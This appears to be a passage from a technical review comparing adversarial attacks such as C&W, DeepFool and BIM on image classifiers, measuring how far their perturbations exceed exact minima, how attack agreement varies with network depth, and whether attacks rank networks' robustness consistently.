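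The shortfalls also clustered by image. If C&W did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for many of the others. On the adversarially trained network, the true ℓ∞ minima for one image of a 9 were between 21% and 47% smaller than C&W's results. Keeping the closest result over all targets, to estimate the untargeted minimum, would correct isolated errors, but it helps much less when C&W does badly for many labels on the same image. Because of this clustering, the 90 searches also provide far less information than 90 independent ones would, and the average of 12% could easily have been different with another ten images.

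C&W's error had little effect on the comparison between the two networks. On the 35 searches that Reluplex completed for both, adversarial training raised the mean true minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. C&W's mean rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training reduced the true minimum, by 12.8% on average.

### Seven attacks on 18 small networks

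Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison, with over 2,200 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used three architectures per dataset and trained each in three ways: ordinarily, adversarially, and adversarially with extra terms and pruning that make ReLU networks easier to verify. They computed exact ℓ∞ distances with MIPVerify, a tool that uses a commercial optimisation solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

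Even so, the networks had to be tiny, ranging from fewer than 2,000 parameters to about 80,000. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified only 48% to 56% of images correctly. MIPVerify had up to two hours for its main run on each image, but failed to prove a minimum for 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. On one CIFAR-10 network it solved only 56% of cases. Marro and Lombardi left out the unsolved cases, so their averages, like those of Carlini and colleagues, may favour the attacks.

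They ran BIM, C&W, DeepFool, FGSM, PGD, the Brendel & Bethge attack and random noise on every image and kept the closest adversarial example. They did this with "strong" settings, which favored accuracy over speed, and with faster "balanced" ones. With the strong settings, the distances were on average 4.09% larger than the true minimum on MNIST and 2.21% larger on CIFAR-10. With the balanced settings, they were 4.65% and 2.04% larger.

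They also fitted a straight line for each network to predict the exact distance from the pool's distance. R², the share of the variation in exact distances that the line accounts for, averaged between 0.990 and 0.998. The worst network was an adversarially trained one for MNIST, where the balanced pool's distance was 9.5% too high but R² was still 0.977.

Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack that always returned distances 10% too large would be almost as useful as an exact one, because users could correct for the error. They tested a version of this idea by fitting lines meant to lie above 99% of the exact distances. On MNIST images not used in the fit, the lines for the strong pool lay above 90% to 99% of the exact distances, depending on the network. However, fitting such a line requires a sample of exact distances, which is not available for large networks.

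### C&W, DeepFool and BIM on their own

Pooling several attacks means keeping the smallest perturbation that any of them finds for each image. This hides an attack's errors wherever another attack did better, so the pool's accuracy does not show that C&W, DeepFool or BIM is accurate alone.

Marro and Lombardi's appendix lists each attack's results separately. Each percentage in the table is the amount by which the attack's mean distance exceeded the exact mean, averaged over nine networks.

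| Attack | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 17.5%, R² 0.910 | 22.6%, R² 0.904 | 10.7%, R² 0.926 | 17.4%, R² 0.923 |
| DeepFool | 21.6%, R² 0.923 | 21.6%, R² 0.923 | 6.1%, R² 0.989 | 6.1%, R² 0.989 |
| BIM | 10.9%, R² 0.966 | 11.7%, R² 0.965 | 20.0%, R² 0.934 | 19.2%, R² 0.954 |
| All seven | 4.1%, R² 0.992 | 4.7%, R² 0.990 | 2.2%, R² 0.997 | 2.0%, R² 0.998 |

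Each of the three attacks was several times less accurate than the pool in nearly every setting, and their ranking depended on the dataset. BIM was the best of them on MNIST and the worst on CIFAR-10, while DeepFool was among the worst on MNIST and the best on CIFAR-10.

DeepFool may have done well on CIFAR-10 because those networks were closer to linear over the distances involved. The one-step FGSM, which is exact for a two-class linear network, also did better there, overestimating the minimum by 32% instead of 44%. BIM may have done worse because its cross-entropy gradient mixes all the rival classes, whereas DeepFool compares them separately. A network that is right only half the time often spreads its probability over several rival classes, so the mixed gradient may not point towards the nearest one.

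To get these results, Marro and Lombardi tuned and modified the attacks in ways that most users don't. They spent about three months choosing the strong settings by hand, and they changed BIM, C&W and DeepFool to return the closest adversarial example found during the search. They also cut DeepFool's deliberate overshoot from the usual 2% to 0.001%.

BIM failed on about 8% of the CIFAR-10 cases with strong settings but always succeeded with balanced settings. The likely cause is the step size. The strong version took 5,000 steps of 0.00001 each, so it could change a pixel value by at most 0.05, and some images need a larger change. The balanced version took 200 steps of 0.001 each, so it could change a pixel value by up to 0.2.

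The exact distances also set a floor on how well the three attacks agree on these networks. By the same geometry that bounds two attacks through a shared third measure, the average R² values imply a linear correlation of at least about 0.83 between any two of the three. (This treats the averages as if they came from a single network.)

### What each attack adds to the pool

Marro and Lombardi also removed the attacks from the pool one at a time. Here is the average overestimate that remained.

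| Attack removed | MNIST, strong | MNIST, balanced | CIFAR-10, strong | CIFAR-10, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09% | 4.65% | 2.21% | 2.04% |
| C&W | 4.65% | 4.93% | 3.83% | 2.18% |
| DeepFool | 4.33% | 5.03% | 4.02% | 4.00% |
| BIM | 4.35% | 5.13% | 2.21% | 2.07% |
| Brendel & Bethge | 6.76% | 7.93% | 2.54% | 4.08% |

Removing FGSM made no difference in any of the four settings.

The Brendel & Bethge attack was a poor estimator by itself. Its mean distance was about 18% too high on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it was 51% too high with balanced settings and 509% with strong ones. Yet in three of the four settings, removing it worsened the pool's estimates more than removing any other attack. A plausible reason is that it starts from a mislabelled image, so it can reach regions that the gradient at the original image leads away from.

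C&W, DeepFool and BIM all belong to the pool without Brendel & Bethge, so the best of the three can never beat the best of that pool. Keeping the best of the three would therefore overestimate the true minimum by an average of at least 6.8% on MNIST and 2.5% on CIFAR-10 with the strong settings, and at least 7.9% and 4.1% with the balanced ones.

BIM was nearly redundant because PGD was also in the pool. With balanced settings on CIFAR-10, BIM's mean distance was 19.2% too high and PGD's was 20.2% too high. Someone who ran only these two attacks might wrongly take their agreement as a sign that both were accurate.

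Less closely related attacks can also share an error. On the one-input network above, DeepFool's first step lands at x = 3, and both C&W and BIM with a search over budgets end there, although the true minimum is less than half as far away. The clustering that Carlini and colleagues found suggests that gradient descent goes wrong in a similar way on some real images. If C&W, DeepFool and BIM all follow the network's gradients in the same wrong direction from such an image, comparing their results won't reveal the error.

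Marro and Lombardi published the exact and attack-generated adversarial examples as a dataset called UG100. Researchers can run a new attack on the same networks and images to measure how far its perturbations are from the true minimum, instead of only comparing it with older attacks.

### AttackBench and its optimality index

Exact distances are not available for the networks people want to evaluate. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) replace the unknown minimum for each image with the smallest perturbation that any attack in their benchmark found. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' designers.

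An attack with more computing time usually finds smaller perturbations, so AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image. A query is either a forward pass, which computes the network's output, or a backward pass, which computes a gradient. The benchmark records the closest adversarial example the attack found at any point, even if the attack would have returned a more distant one. For attacks such as BIM that need a perturbation budget, it searches over ten budgets and splits the 2,000 queries among them.

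Cinà and colleagues then draw two robustness curves for each network, one from the attack's distances and one from the best distances. Their index, which they call optimality, is

optimality = (a·ε₀ − A_attack) / (a·ε₀ − A_best).

Here a is the network's accuracy on unperturbed images, and ε₀ is the perturbation size at which the best curve reaches zero. A_attack and A_best are the areas under the attack's curve and the best curve from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 100% if it matches the best distance on every image and 0% if it finds no adversarial examples within ε₀. The attack's global optimality is its average score over several networks.

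Optimality depends on how the best distances vary between images as well as on how far an attack exceeds them, so an optimality of 90% does not mean that distances are 10% too large. For example, if four correctly classified images have best distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, then ε₀ is 4, and the area under a curve is the average distance, with anything above 4 counted as 4. An attack that doubles every distance has an area of 3.5, while the best area is 2.5, so its optimality is (4 − 3.5)/(4 − 2.5), or 33%. If the best distances are instead 1, 1, 1 and 10, the same doubling scores 89%, because the one very robust image raises ε₀ to 10 and the errors on the other three are small by comparison.

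The index also compares an attack only with the best result from the pool, which *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) calls an "empirical best solution". Scionis and colleagues, who use the index to choose ensembles of attacks, stress that it is relative to the pool. If every attack misses the closest adversarial example, an attack can score 100% and still be far from the minimum. On small networks, the best distances found by the pool of seven attacks were only 2% to 5% too high on average, and AttackBench's pool is much larger and more varied, which is encouraging. But nobody has checked a pool against exact distances on a network of this size.

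### Where the three attacks stand

Cinà and colleagues report optimality for five CIFAR-10 networks. The table uses C&W from the AdvLib library, and DeepFool and BIM from Foolbox. For C&W and BIM, these implementations had the highest average optimality in both norms.

| Network | C&W, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | BIM, ℓ2 | C&W, ℓ∞ | DeepFool, ℓ∞ | BIM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended wide ResNet | 96.0% | 67.2% | 97.4% | 61.0% | 67.0% | 98.4% |
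| Certified defence | 58.2% | 57.6% | 71.5% | 77.0% | 79.5% | 95.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 81.3% | 27.1% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 27.0% | 98.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.0% | 0.9% | 82.2% | 81.4% | 0.9% | 83.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 94.4% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 94.9% | 59.7% | 98.0% |
| Average | 81.8% | 40.6% | 88.3% | 63.0% | 46.8% | 94.7% |

BIM outperformed C&W and DeepFool on every network and in both norms, although its designers did not intend it to find minimal perturbations. In ℓ∞, it ranked third among all the attacks on CIFAR-10 and fourth on ImageNet. Neither C&W nor DeepFool reached the top five in any norm on either dataset. DDN led in ℓ2, averaging 92.9% on CIFAR-10.

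Cinà and colleagues had to fit C&W's whole search over c into 2,000 queries, so its scores partly reflect that limit. C&W still scored 96% in ℓ2 on the undefended network, so the limit did little harm there. The ℓ∞ version was much less reliable. On the confidence-calibrated network, it found an adversarial example for every image but scored only 0.6%, so nearly all its perturbations were far too large.

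DeepFool had the opposite problem, because it stops when the label changes and leaves most of its allowed queries unused. On the undefended network in ℓ2, Foolbox's version used 161 of the 2,000 queries, and the original code got the same score with 28. A line search would improve these results, as it does elsewhere, but it could hardly give DeepFool a good score on the k-winners-take-all network. DeepFool changed the label of every image there in ℓ2 but scored 0.9%, probably because abrupt changes in the gradient gave its steps the wrong length.

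The choice of software can matter more than the choice of attack. In ℓ2, Foolbox's BIM averages 88% over the five networks, while the ART library's BIM averages about 23%. C&W averages between 65% and 82%, depending on the library. Part of the reason is that some implementations waste computation. Cinà and colleagues found a C&W implementation that computes the gradients of two logits separately, which takes two backward passes where one would do. Siedel and colleagues found that ART's DeepFool did not give tight distances, and that its PGD variants used their full budget instead of stopping when the label changed. ART has a function that stops some attacks early, but they found that it worked only for an iterated version of FGSM, and even then the perturbations were not competitive.

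On the small CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool was the most accurate single attack in ℓ∞ and BIM's distances were about 20% too high, but on all five of AttackBench's networks BIM was clearly ahead of DeepFool. AttackBench's networks are larger and deeper, and several have defences. The attack settings also differed, because Cinà and colleagues used the defaults, whereas Marro and Lombardi had tuned theirs for months. It is therefore unclear how much of the reversal is due to the networks.

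## Whether agreement weakens in deeper networks

In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, the deepest networks had the highest rank correlations on CIFAR-10, while on CIFAR-100 C&W's coefficient fell from 0.928 to 0.910 as depth increased. These figures show no consistent decline, but a comparison of three networks with different designs could easily miss one. A decline is plausible because depth could make each of the three attacks less accurate in a different way. The correlation between two attacks can also fall without either becoming less accurate.

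### How depth could make the searches less accurate

DeepFool assumes that the network's score is nearly linear between the image and the boundary. Suppose the score must change by F to reach the boundary. It starts changing at a rate of g per unit of distance, and that rate increases by h per unit. The image reaches the boundary at the distance t where F = gt + ht²/2. DeepFool divides F by the initial rate, so its first step is

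F/g = t(1 + ht/2g).

DeepFool's step is too long by the fraction ht/2g. For the ellipse, g is 4.47, h is 6.8 and t is 0.353 along the starting gradient, so the step is 27% too long, which explains its length of 0.447.

DeepFool's relative error depends on both the distance to the boundary and how much the score bends, h. If a deeper network doubles h but halves the distance, the relative error stays the same. In undefended networks the boundary is very close, so the score can bend a good deal before DeepFool's relative error becomes large.

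A curved boundary can also send DeepFool in the wrong direction. If the boundary is flat near the point where the perturbation meets it, an error of θ degrees multiplies the perturbation's length by 1/cos θ. An error of 10° adds 1.5%, 30° adds 15% and 60° doubles the length. Slight curvature hardly matters, but strong curvature near some images would lengthen their perturbations far more than those of other images and change the images' ranking by perturbation length.

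BIM works poorly when the gradient changes quickly as the image changes. Suppose the gradient for one pixel is positive until the pixel's value has risen by 0.02, and negative beyond that. With steps of 0.001, BIM raises the value by about 0.02 and keeps it there. With steps of 0.05, the value alternates between its original level and 0.05 above it, and the final value depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. If deeper networks have more such reversals, BIM's results will depend more on its step size, and so will its agreement with the other attacks.

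C&W can miss the nearest part of the decision boundary when several parts lie close to the image. Croce and Hein (2018) explain why this is hard to avoid in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each. The closest adversarial example in a region usually lies where several regions meet, which leaves far too many neighbouring regions to check. Even if all the neighbours could be checked, they might all be worse than a region further away, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

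More regions do not necessarily give a search more places to get stuck, since neighbouring regions may differ only slightly. A search can also get stuck in a shallow network. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with one hidden layer, Croce and Hein's own attack returned perturbations more than 5% longer than C&W's for 79 of 1,000 images. After they ran it six more times on these images, starting each run from the previous result, it had found shorter perturbations than C&W's for 24 of them.

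### Measurements of curvature and gradients

The principal curvatures of a surface at a given point describe how much it bends in different directions. The decision boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one fewer than the number of pixel values in an image.

The strongest evidence that depth increases curvature is theoretical. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) starts from a flat boundary in a network's last layer and computes that boundary's shape in input space. Some of the principal curvatures grow exponentially with the number of layers. Fawzi and colleagues note that this result concerns networks with random weights. Training could make the boundary flatter or more curved.

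In trained networks, the decision boundary is flat in most directions. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the boundary's principal curvatures near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and Network in Network. In both networks, the great majority of curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative. The boundary tended to curve in the same few directions near different images.

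Even if the boundary is flat in most directions, DeepFool's linear approximation could be inaccurate, because attacks may not meet the boundary at typical places. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) computed curvatures at 50 boundary points and found a higher mean curvature for boundaries between a test image and an adversarial image than for those between two test images. Measurements between ordinary images may therefore understate the curvature that an attack encounters.

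Curvature is also difficult to compare across networks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) points out that the curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is either zero or undefined. The boundary consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so any measured value depends on how the researchers smoothed the creases or how far apart they compared gradients. Comparing a shallow network with a deep one requires the same method and distance for both.

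Boundary curvature also explains only part of DeepFool's error. Fawzi and colleagues give examples of highly nonlinear scores whose boundaries are flat. If the score depends on the image only through one weighted sum of its pixel values, every gradient points along the same line and the boundary is flat, however unevenly the score changes. DeepFool then finds the right direction and errs only in the length of the perturbation, which a line search can correct.

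There seem to be fewer measurements of how quickly gradients change at different depths. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' proof that DeepFool converges requires the boundary to be closer than (ζ/β)², where ζ is the smallest length of the gradient near the image and β is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes. If a deeper network had twice the β and the same ζ, the distance covered by the proof would shrink to a quarter. DeepFool might still converge beyond that distance, but the proof would not guarantee it.

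*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* gives a theoretical limit on how much a network can amplify a small change to its input, which is the product of the sizes (norms) of the layers' weight matrices. If each layer can amplify a change by at most a factor of 1.2, the limit is about 2.5 for five layers and 38 for twenty.

The measured difference was much smaller. Under DeepFool's perturbations, the relative change in the output was on average about 100 times the relative change in the input for AlexNet, which has eight layers, and 117 times for VGG-19, which has nineteen. These figures measure how steep the scores are but not how quickly the slope changes, and a steep score is not a problem for DeepFool or BIM if its slope is constant.

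Two other observations suggest that gradients remain fairly steady in deep networks. On most ImageNet photographs, DeepFool needed fewer than four iterations for both AlexNet and VGG-19. Etmann and colleagues prove that DeepFool's first estimate is exact if the network is linear all the way to the boundary. They say this condition usually fails in practice, but the estimate correlated well with C&W's distance on their gradient-penalised ResNet-50.

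### The same design with one, five and ten hidden layers

Croce and Hein came closest to testing depth by itself. They trained fully connected networks with one, five and ten hidden layers of 1,024 units each on MNIST, German traffic signs and CIFAR-10, both with and without adversarial training. They compared the ℓ2 perturbations from DeepFool and C&W with those from their own attack, which solves exactly for the closest adversarial example in each region it visits.

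The table gives the average percentage by which each attack's perturbation exceeded theirs.

| Dataset and training | DeepFool, 1 layer | DeepFool, 5 layers | DeepFool, 10 layers | C&W, 1 layer | C&W, 5 layers | C&W, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 15.7% | 12.0% | 18.8% | 2.9% | 2.1% | −1.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 110.7% | 40.4% | 108.4% | 6.6% | 1.3% | −0.3% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 8.7% | 22.2% | 34.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
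| Traffic signs, adversarial | 9.4% | 30.8% | 58.3% | 6.5% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.6% | 9.6% | 21.2% | 9.0% | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 4.9% | 9.0% | 16.0% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 7.9% |

DeepFool's excess grew steadily with depth on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, under both kinds of training. On MNIST it fell and then rose. C&W's excess did not grow overall on any dataset.

The comparison probably understates the errors in the deeper networks. Croce and Hein's attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image, which is a smaller share of the total when the network has more layers. They also considered only one wrong label for the networks with five and ten layers, but every wrong label for those with a single layer. Both limits make Croce and Hein's perturbations longer than necessary, so the other attacks look more accurate than they are. The growth in DeepFool's excess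 over Croce and Hein's perturbations is therefore credible, but the small decline in C&W's excess doesn't show that C&W became more accurate.

The gap between DeepFool's and C&W's perturbation sizes grows in these deeper networks. Dividing DeepFool's average by C&W's roughly removes the effect of a weaker reference attack. On the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's perturbations go from about 3% shorter than C&W's with one layer to 13% longer with ten. On traffic signs, they go from 2% longer to 32% longer.

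Attacks can disagree about the size of the perturbations and still rank the images in the same order. Croce and Hein don't report correlations, but they do report the smallest and largest ratios of C&W's perturbation length to theirs. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the ratios ranged from 0.93 to 1.80 with one hidden layer and from 0.72 to 2.23 with ten. On traffic signs, the largest ratio rose from 2.07 to 5.07. They used 1,000 images for one layer and 500 for ten, and a smaller sample would normally have a narrower range.

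The lower extremes may come from the restriction to one wrong label, since C&W could find a closer boundary with another class. The restriction cannot explain why the upper extremes are higher, because in those cases C&W missed a much smaller perturbation. The higher values are consistent with C&W getting stuck further from the minimum on some images in deeper networks, but a maximum depends on a single image.

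Croce and Hein also computed the exact minimum ℓ2 perturbations for two tiny MNIST networks. On the network with one hidden layer, C&W's perturbations were on average 2.7% longer than the minimum and DeepFool's were 12.3% longer. On the network with two, these averages rose to 6.9% and 14.3%, but the error of the older L-BFGS attack fell from 27.5% to 1.8%. The comparison used only 50 images and one network of each depth, so the extra layer may have little to do with these differences.

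### A narrower range of distances

The correlation between two attacks can fall with depth even if their errors stay the same. Suppose T is the logarithm of an image's true distance and has a standard deviation of σ across images. One attack's estimate of T is T + U and the other's is T + V. The errors U and V each have a standard deviation of e and are unrelated to each other and to T.

The attacks' estimates vary together only through T, so their covariance is σ². Each estimate has a variance of σ² + e². The linear correlation is therefore

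r = σ² / (σ² + e²).

An attack can only overestimate the distance, so U and V have positive averages, but adding a constant to every estimate does not change the correlation.

Suppose e is 0.3, so errors typically vary by a factor of 1.35. The correlation is 1/1.09, or 0.92, when σ is 1.0, and 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, when σ is 0.4. The coefficient could therefore fall from 0.92 to 0.64 in a deeper network because the images had become more alike in difficulty, even if the attacks were just as reliable.

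A narrower range reduces agreement less when the attacks are similar. If the two errors have a correlation of c, the formula becomes (σ² + ce²)/(σ² + e²). With c = 0.8, the same change in σ lowers the coefficient only from 0.98 to 0.93. So BIM and PGD could still agree in a network where BIM and C&W no longer did.

The ratio of the two attacks' estimates shows which explanation is right. Its logarithm is U − V, which doesn't depend on T and has a standard deviation of e√2, or 0.42, for both values of σ. If a deeper network has a lower correlation but the ratio varies no more than in a shallower one, the range of distances has narrowed. If the ratio varies more, at least one attack's errors have changed.

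There is little evidence that depth narrows the range of perturbation sizes. DeepFool's perturbations spanned several orders of magnitude on both AlexNet and VGG-19. The smallest were around 10⁻⁸ of the image's length for AlexNet and 10⁻⁷ for VGG-19, but these extremes are weak evidence of the spread across typical images.

### What else changes with depth

Researchers usually use deeper networks for harder datasets. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on two-layer networks for MNIST, a three-layer LeNet and a Network in Network for CIFAR-10, and CaffeNet and GoogLeNet for ImageNet. A trend across these networks could come from the images, the number of classes or the depth of the network. Etmann and colleagues attribute the strong nonlinearity of their ImageNet networks to the difficulty of the task, and suggest that their MNIST network was more linear because the task was simple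 and the network fairly shallow.

Input size matters most when the attacks use different norms. A perturbation's ℓ2 size can be up to 28 times its ℓ∞ size for MNIST, 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph. An ℓ2 attack and an ℓ∞ attack can therefore differ more in how they rank ImageNet photographs, whatever the network's depth.

Making a network deeper requires either more weights or narrower layers, so the effect of depth cannot be completely isolated. Croce and Hein kept the width at 1,024 units, and their CIFAR-10 networks grew from about 3 million weights to 13 million.

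Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers, make the number of layers a poor guide to how a network behaves. *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that these connections may reduce the amplification of small changes. DenseNets have many of them, which could be why their coefficients on CIFAR-10 were so high. Those coefficients contradict any simple rule that deeper networks produce less agreement.

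Differences in accuracy could also explain the results. On both datasets, the least accurate network had the highest coefficient for BIM, PGD, C&W and L-BFGS. On CIFAR-10 this was DenseNet, for which Raina and Gales report an accuracy of no more than 90.2%, compared with 93.3% for VGG-19 and 96.2% for ResNeXt-29. On CIFAR-100 it was VGG-19, at 71.8%, compared with over 82% for the others. Accuracy therefore fits these data better than depth does, although with only three networks per dataset the match could be a coincidence.

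A less accurate network might leave more images very close to the boundary, which would widen the range of distances and raise every coefficient. For this alone to explain the gap between DenseNet and ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10, the formula above implies that distances, relative to the attacks' errors, would have to vary about 1.7 to 1.9 times as much on DenseNet as on ResNeXt-29. Raina and Gales could check this from the perturbation sizes they already have.

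Adjusting for accuracy would be difficult because researchers disagree about how it relates to robustness. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) compared eight networks and found that the more accurate ones took larger perturbations to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* found the opposite tendency among 18 ImageNet networks.

### An experiment that would isolate depth

With a few changes, Croce and Hein's design could test whether agreement weakens with depth. A researcher would train one family of networks on one dataset at several depths, for example ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers on CIFAR-10. Each depth needs several networks trained from different random starting weights, to show how much the coefficients vary when depth stays the same. Training every network to about the same accuracy would keep differences in accuracy from confounding the comparison. Repeating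 the experiment without skip connections, and again with the same number of weights at every depth, would test whether either factor accounts for an apparent effect of depth.

All the attacks should use the same norm, and ℓ2 is the natural choice. The attacks would be C&W, DeepFool followed by a line search, and the ℓ2 version of BIM with a search over perturbation budgets. The researcher would keep doubling the iterations of C&W and BIM until the perturbations stopped shrinking, since a fixed number might be enough for a shallow network but too few for a deep one.

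The images must also be the same for every network. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* started with a common set of 1,000 images but excluded the ones each network misclassified, so different networks could be tested on different images. Using only images that every network classifies correctly avoids this. With 1,000 images, a correlation of 0.9 has a sampling error of about 0.006, so differences between training runs would probably add more uncertainty than the number of images.

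The researcher should save every perturbation size and compute the correlations, the spread of distances and the spread of the ratios between attacks. Different causes would leave different patterns:

| Result as depth increases | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Correlations fall, but the ratios between attacks vary no more than before | A narrower range of true distances |
| DeepFool's ratios to both other attacks vary more, and correcting its direction removes the change | A more curved boundary |
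| BIM's ratios vary more, but less so with smaller steps | Gradients that change more quickly |
| C&W's ratios vary more, but less so with restarts from random points | More local minima |

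## Whether attacks rank whole networks in the same order

Attacks can put the images in exactly the same order of difficulty within every network and still disagree about which network is more robust. Two linear classifiers with two inputs each show how this can happen without any error in the search. Classifier A has weights (3, 4) and gives an image a score of 1.4. Classifier B has weights (5, 0) and gives the same image a score of 1.2. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the formulas for linear classifiers give the exact distances to the decision boundary:

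| Classifier | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, weights (3, 4) | 1.4/5 = 0.28 | 1.4/7 = 0.20 |
| B, weights (5, 0) | 1.2/5 = 0.24 | 1.2/5 = 0.24 |

A is more robust than B in ℓ2 but less robust in ℓ∞. Within each classifier, the two norms still rank the images in the same order, because A's ℓ2 distance is always 1.4 times its ℓ∞ distance and B's two distances are always equal.

A's distance is 17% larger than B's in ℓ2, but switching to ℓ∞ divides A's distance by 1.4 and leaves B's unchanged, so B ranks as more robust. The ratio between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances can also differ between real networks. C&W and DeepFool usually run in ℓ2 and BIM in ℓ∞, so they could rank networks differently even if each found the true minimum. An attack can also reverse the ranking if its error differs between networks.

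### Early comparisons

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method on three pairs of networks. The sizes in the table are fractions of the image's ℓ2 length.

| Network | Dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 3.5 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 4.3 |
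| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 5.2 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | 13 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | 25 |

Only the two ImageNet networks change order. DeepFool's distance is 1.4 times as large for CaffeNet as for GoogLeNet, but the ratio in the last column is 1.9 times as large for GoogLeNet, which reverses the ranking. The CIFAR-10 networks keep their order, but LeNet's lead shrinks from 30% to 8%. In ℓ∞, LeNet again ranks first under both methods, by 88% with DeepFool and by 17% with the fast gradient sign method.

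A poor search may not be the only cause of the ImageNet reversal. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast gradient sign method one budget for the whole dataset, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of the images. That budget reflects the images that are hardest to fool, whereas DeepFool's figure is an average over all images. If the 90% includes images misclassified before any perturbation, CaffeNet also needed fewer new errors to reach it, because it misclassified 43% of unperturbed images and GoogLeNet only 31%.

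They also trained the Network in Network further on fast-gradient examples, at a low learning rate, and measured its robustness with both methods after each pass. DeepFool showed that the network became less robust after the first pass. The fast gradient sign method missed this loss and overestimated the effect of the training.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, by Su, Zhang and colleagues, comes closer to testing BIM against C&W across many networks. It covers 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, including AlexNet, the VGGs, ResNets, DenseNets and MobileNets. For each network, they measured BIM's distance in ℓ∞ and C&W's in ℓ2, using binary search over BIM's budget and C&W's constant. They also computed CLEVER scores for 100 of the 1,000 images. In their main comparison, each attack targeted a random wrong label, so the results don't directly estimate the smallest perturbation.

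The two attacks gave similar results overall. AlexNet was the most robust network, MobileNet-0.50-160 was among the most vulnerable, and networks from the same family had similar distances. When Su and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, they found the same trends.

The measures differed more on the size of the gaps between networks. For each measure, Su and colleagues fitted a line to six networks that best combined accuracy and robustness. On these lines, halving AlexNet's error rate would reduce its BIM distance by 53%, its C&W distance by 65% and its CLEVER score by 37%. They show the networks' order only in plots, without rank correlations. They report that deeper ResNets, Inception networks and DenseNets were slightly more robust, but only for ℓ∞.

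The ℓ2 comparison also depends on an adjustment for image size. Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels because the networks take inputs of different sizes. But when every pixel changes by the same amount, the ℓ2 distance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, so a network whose inputs have four times as many pixels gets half the score for the same change per pixel. The ℓ∞ distances need no such adjustment.

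Even a single attack can produce contradictory rankings. When Su and colleagues ran C&W with its margin κ set to 40, it almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, which would make that network look very robust, but the small perturbation distances showed the opposite. The networks' logits have different ranges, so the same margin is much harder to reach on some networks than on others.

### When only the attacks change

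A July 2026 study by Scionis and colleagues makes it possible to separate the effects of the attack, the perturbation size and the norm. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. Their pool contained seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, including DDN, FMN and a new version of PGD. They also ran each attack against the nine most likely wrong labels, and from five random starting points if the attack supported them.

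Running the whole pool on every network would take a lot of compute, so they built smaller ensembles. They started with no attacks, then repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack would most increase average optimality (AttackBench's measure of closeness to the pool's best distances) per extra query, until they reached 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. They used 17 networks to choose the ensembles and 13 others to test them. On the test networks, the largest ensembles averaged 98.9% optimality in ℓ1 and 99.6% in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

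The attack that performs best alone can add nothing to an ensemble. DDN ranked first in AttackBench for ℓ2, but the ensemble procedure gave it no queries in that norm. Most of the queries went to ALMA and PDGD, including their extra runs.

Scionis and colleagues compared the ensembles with AutoAttack, which runs two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, then FAB, then Square, an attack that uses no gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one perturbation size. The ensembles and AutoAttack therefore give two rankings of the same networks in the same norm and at the same perturbation size.

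The published accuracies show that these rankings are almost identical. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between them is above 0.99 in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On ImageNet, one pair of adjacent networks swaps places in ℓ1, another pair swaps in ℓ2, and the ℓ∞ order is the same. A network can keep its position even when one attack is much stronger against it than the other. One ImageNet network kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ2 but only 15.5% under the largest ensemble, and it ranked fifth of ten under both.

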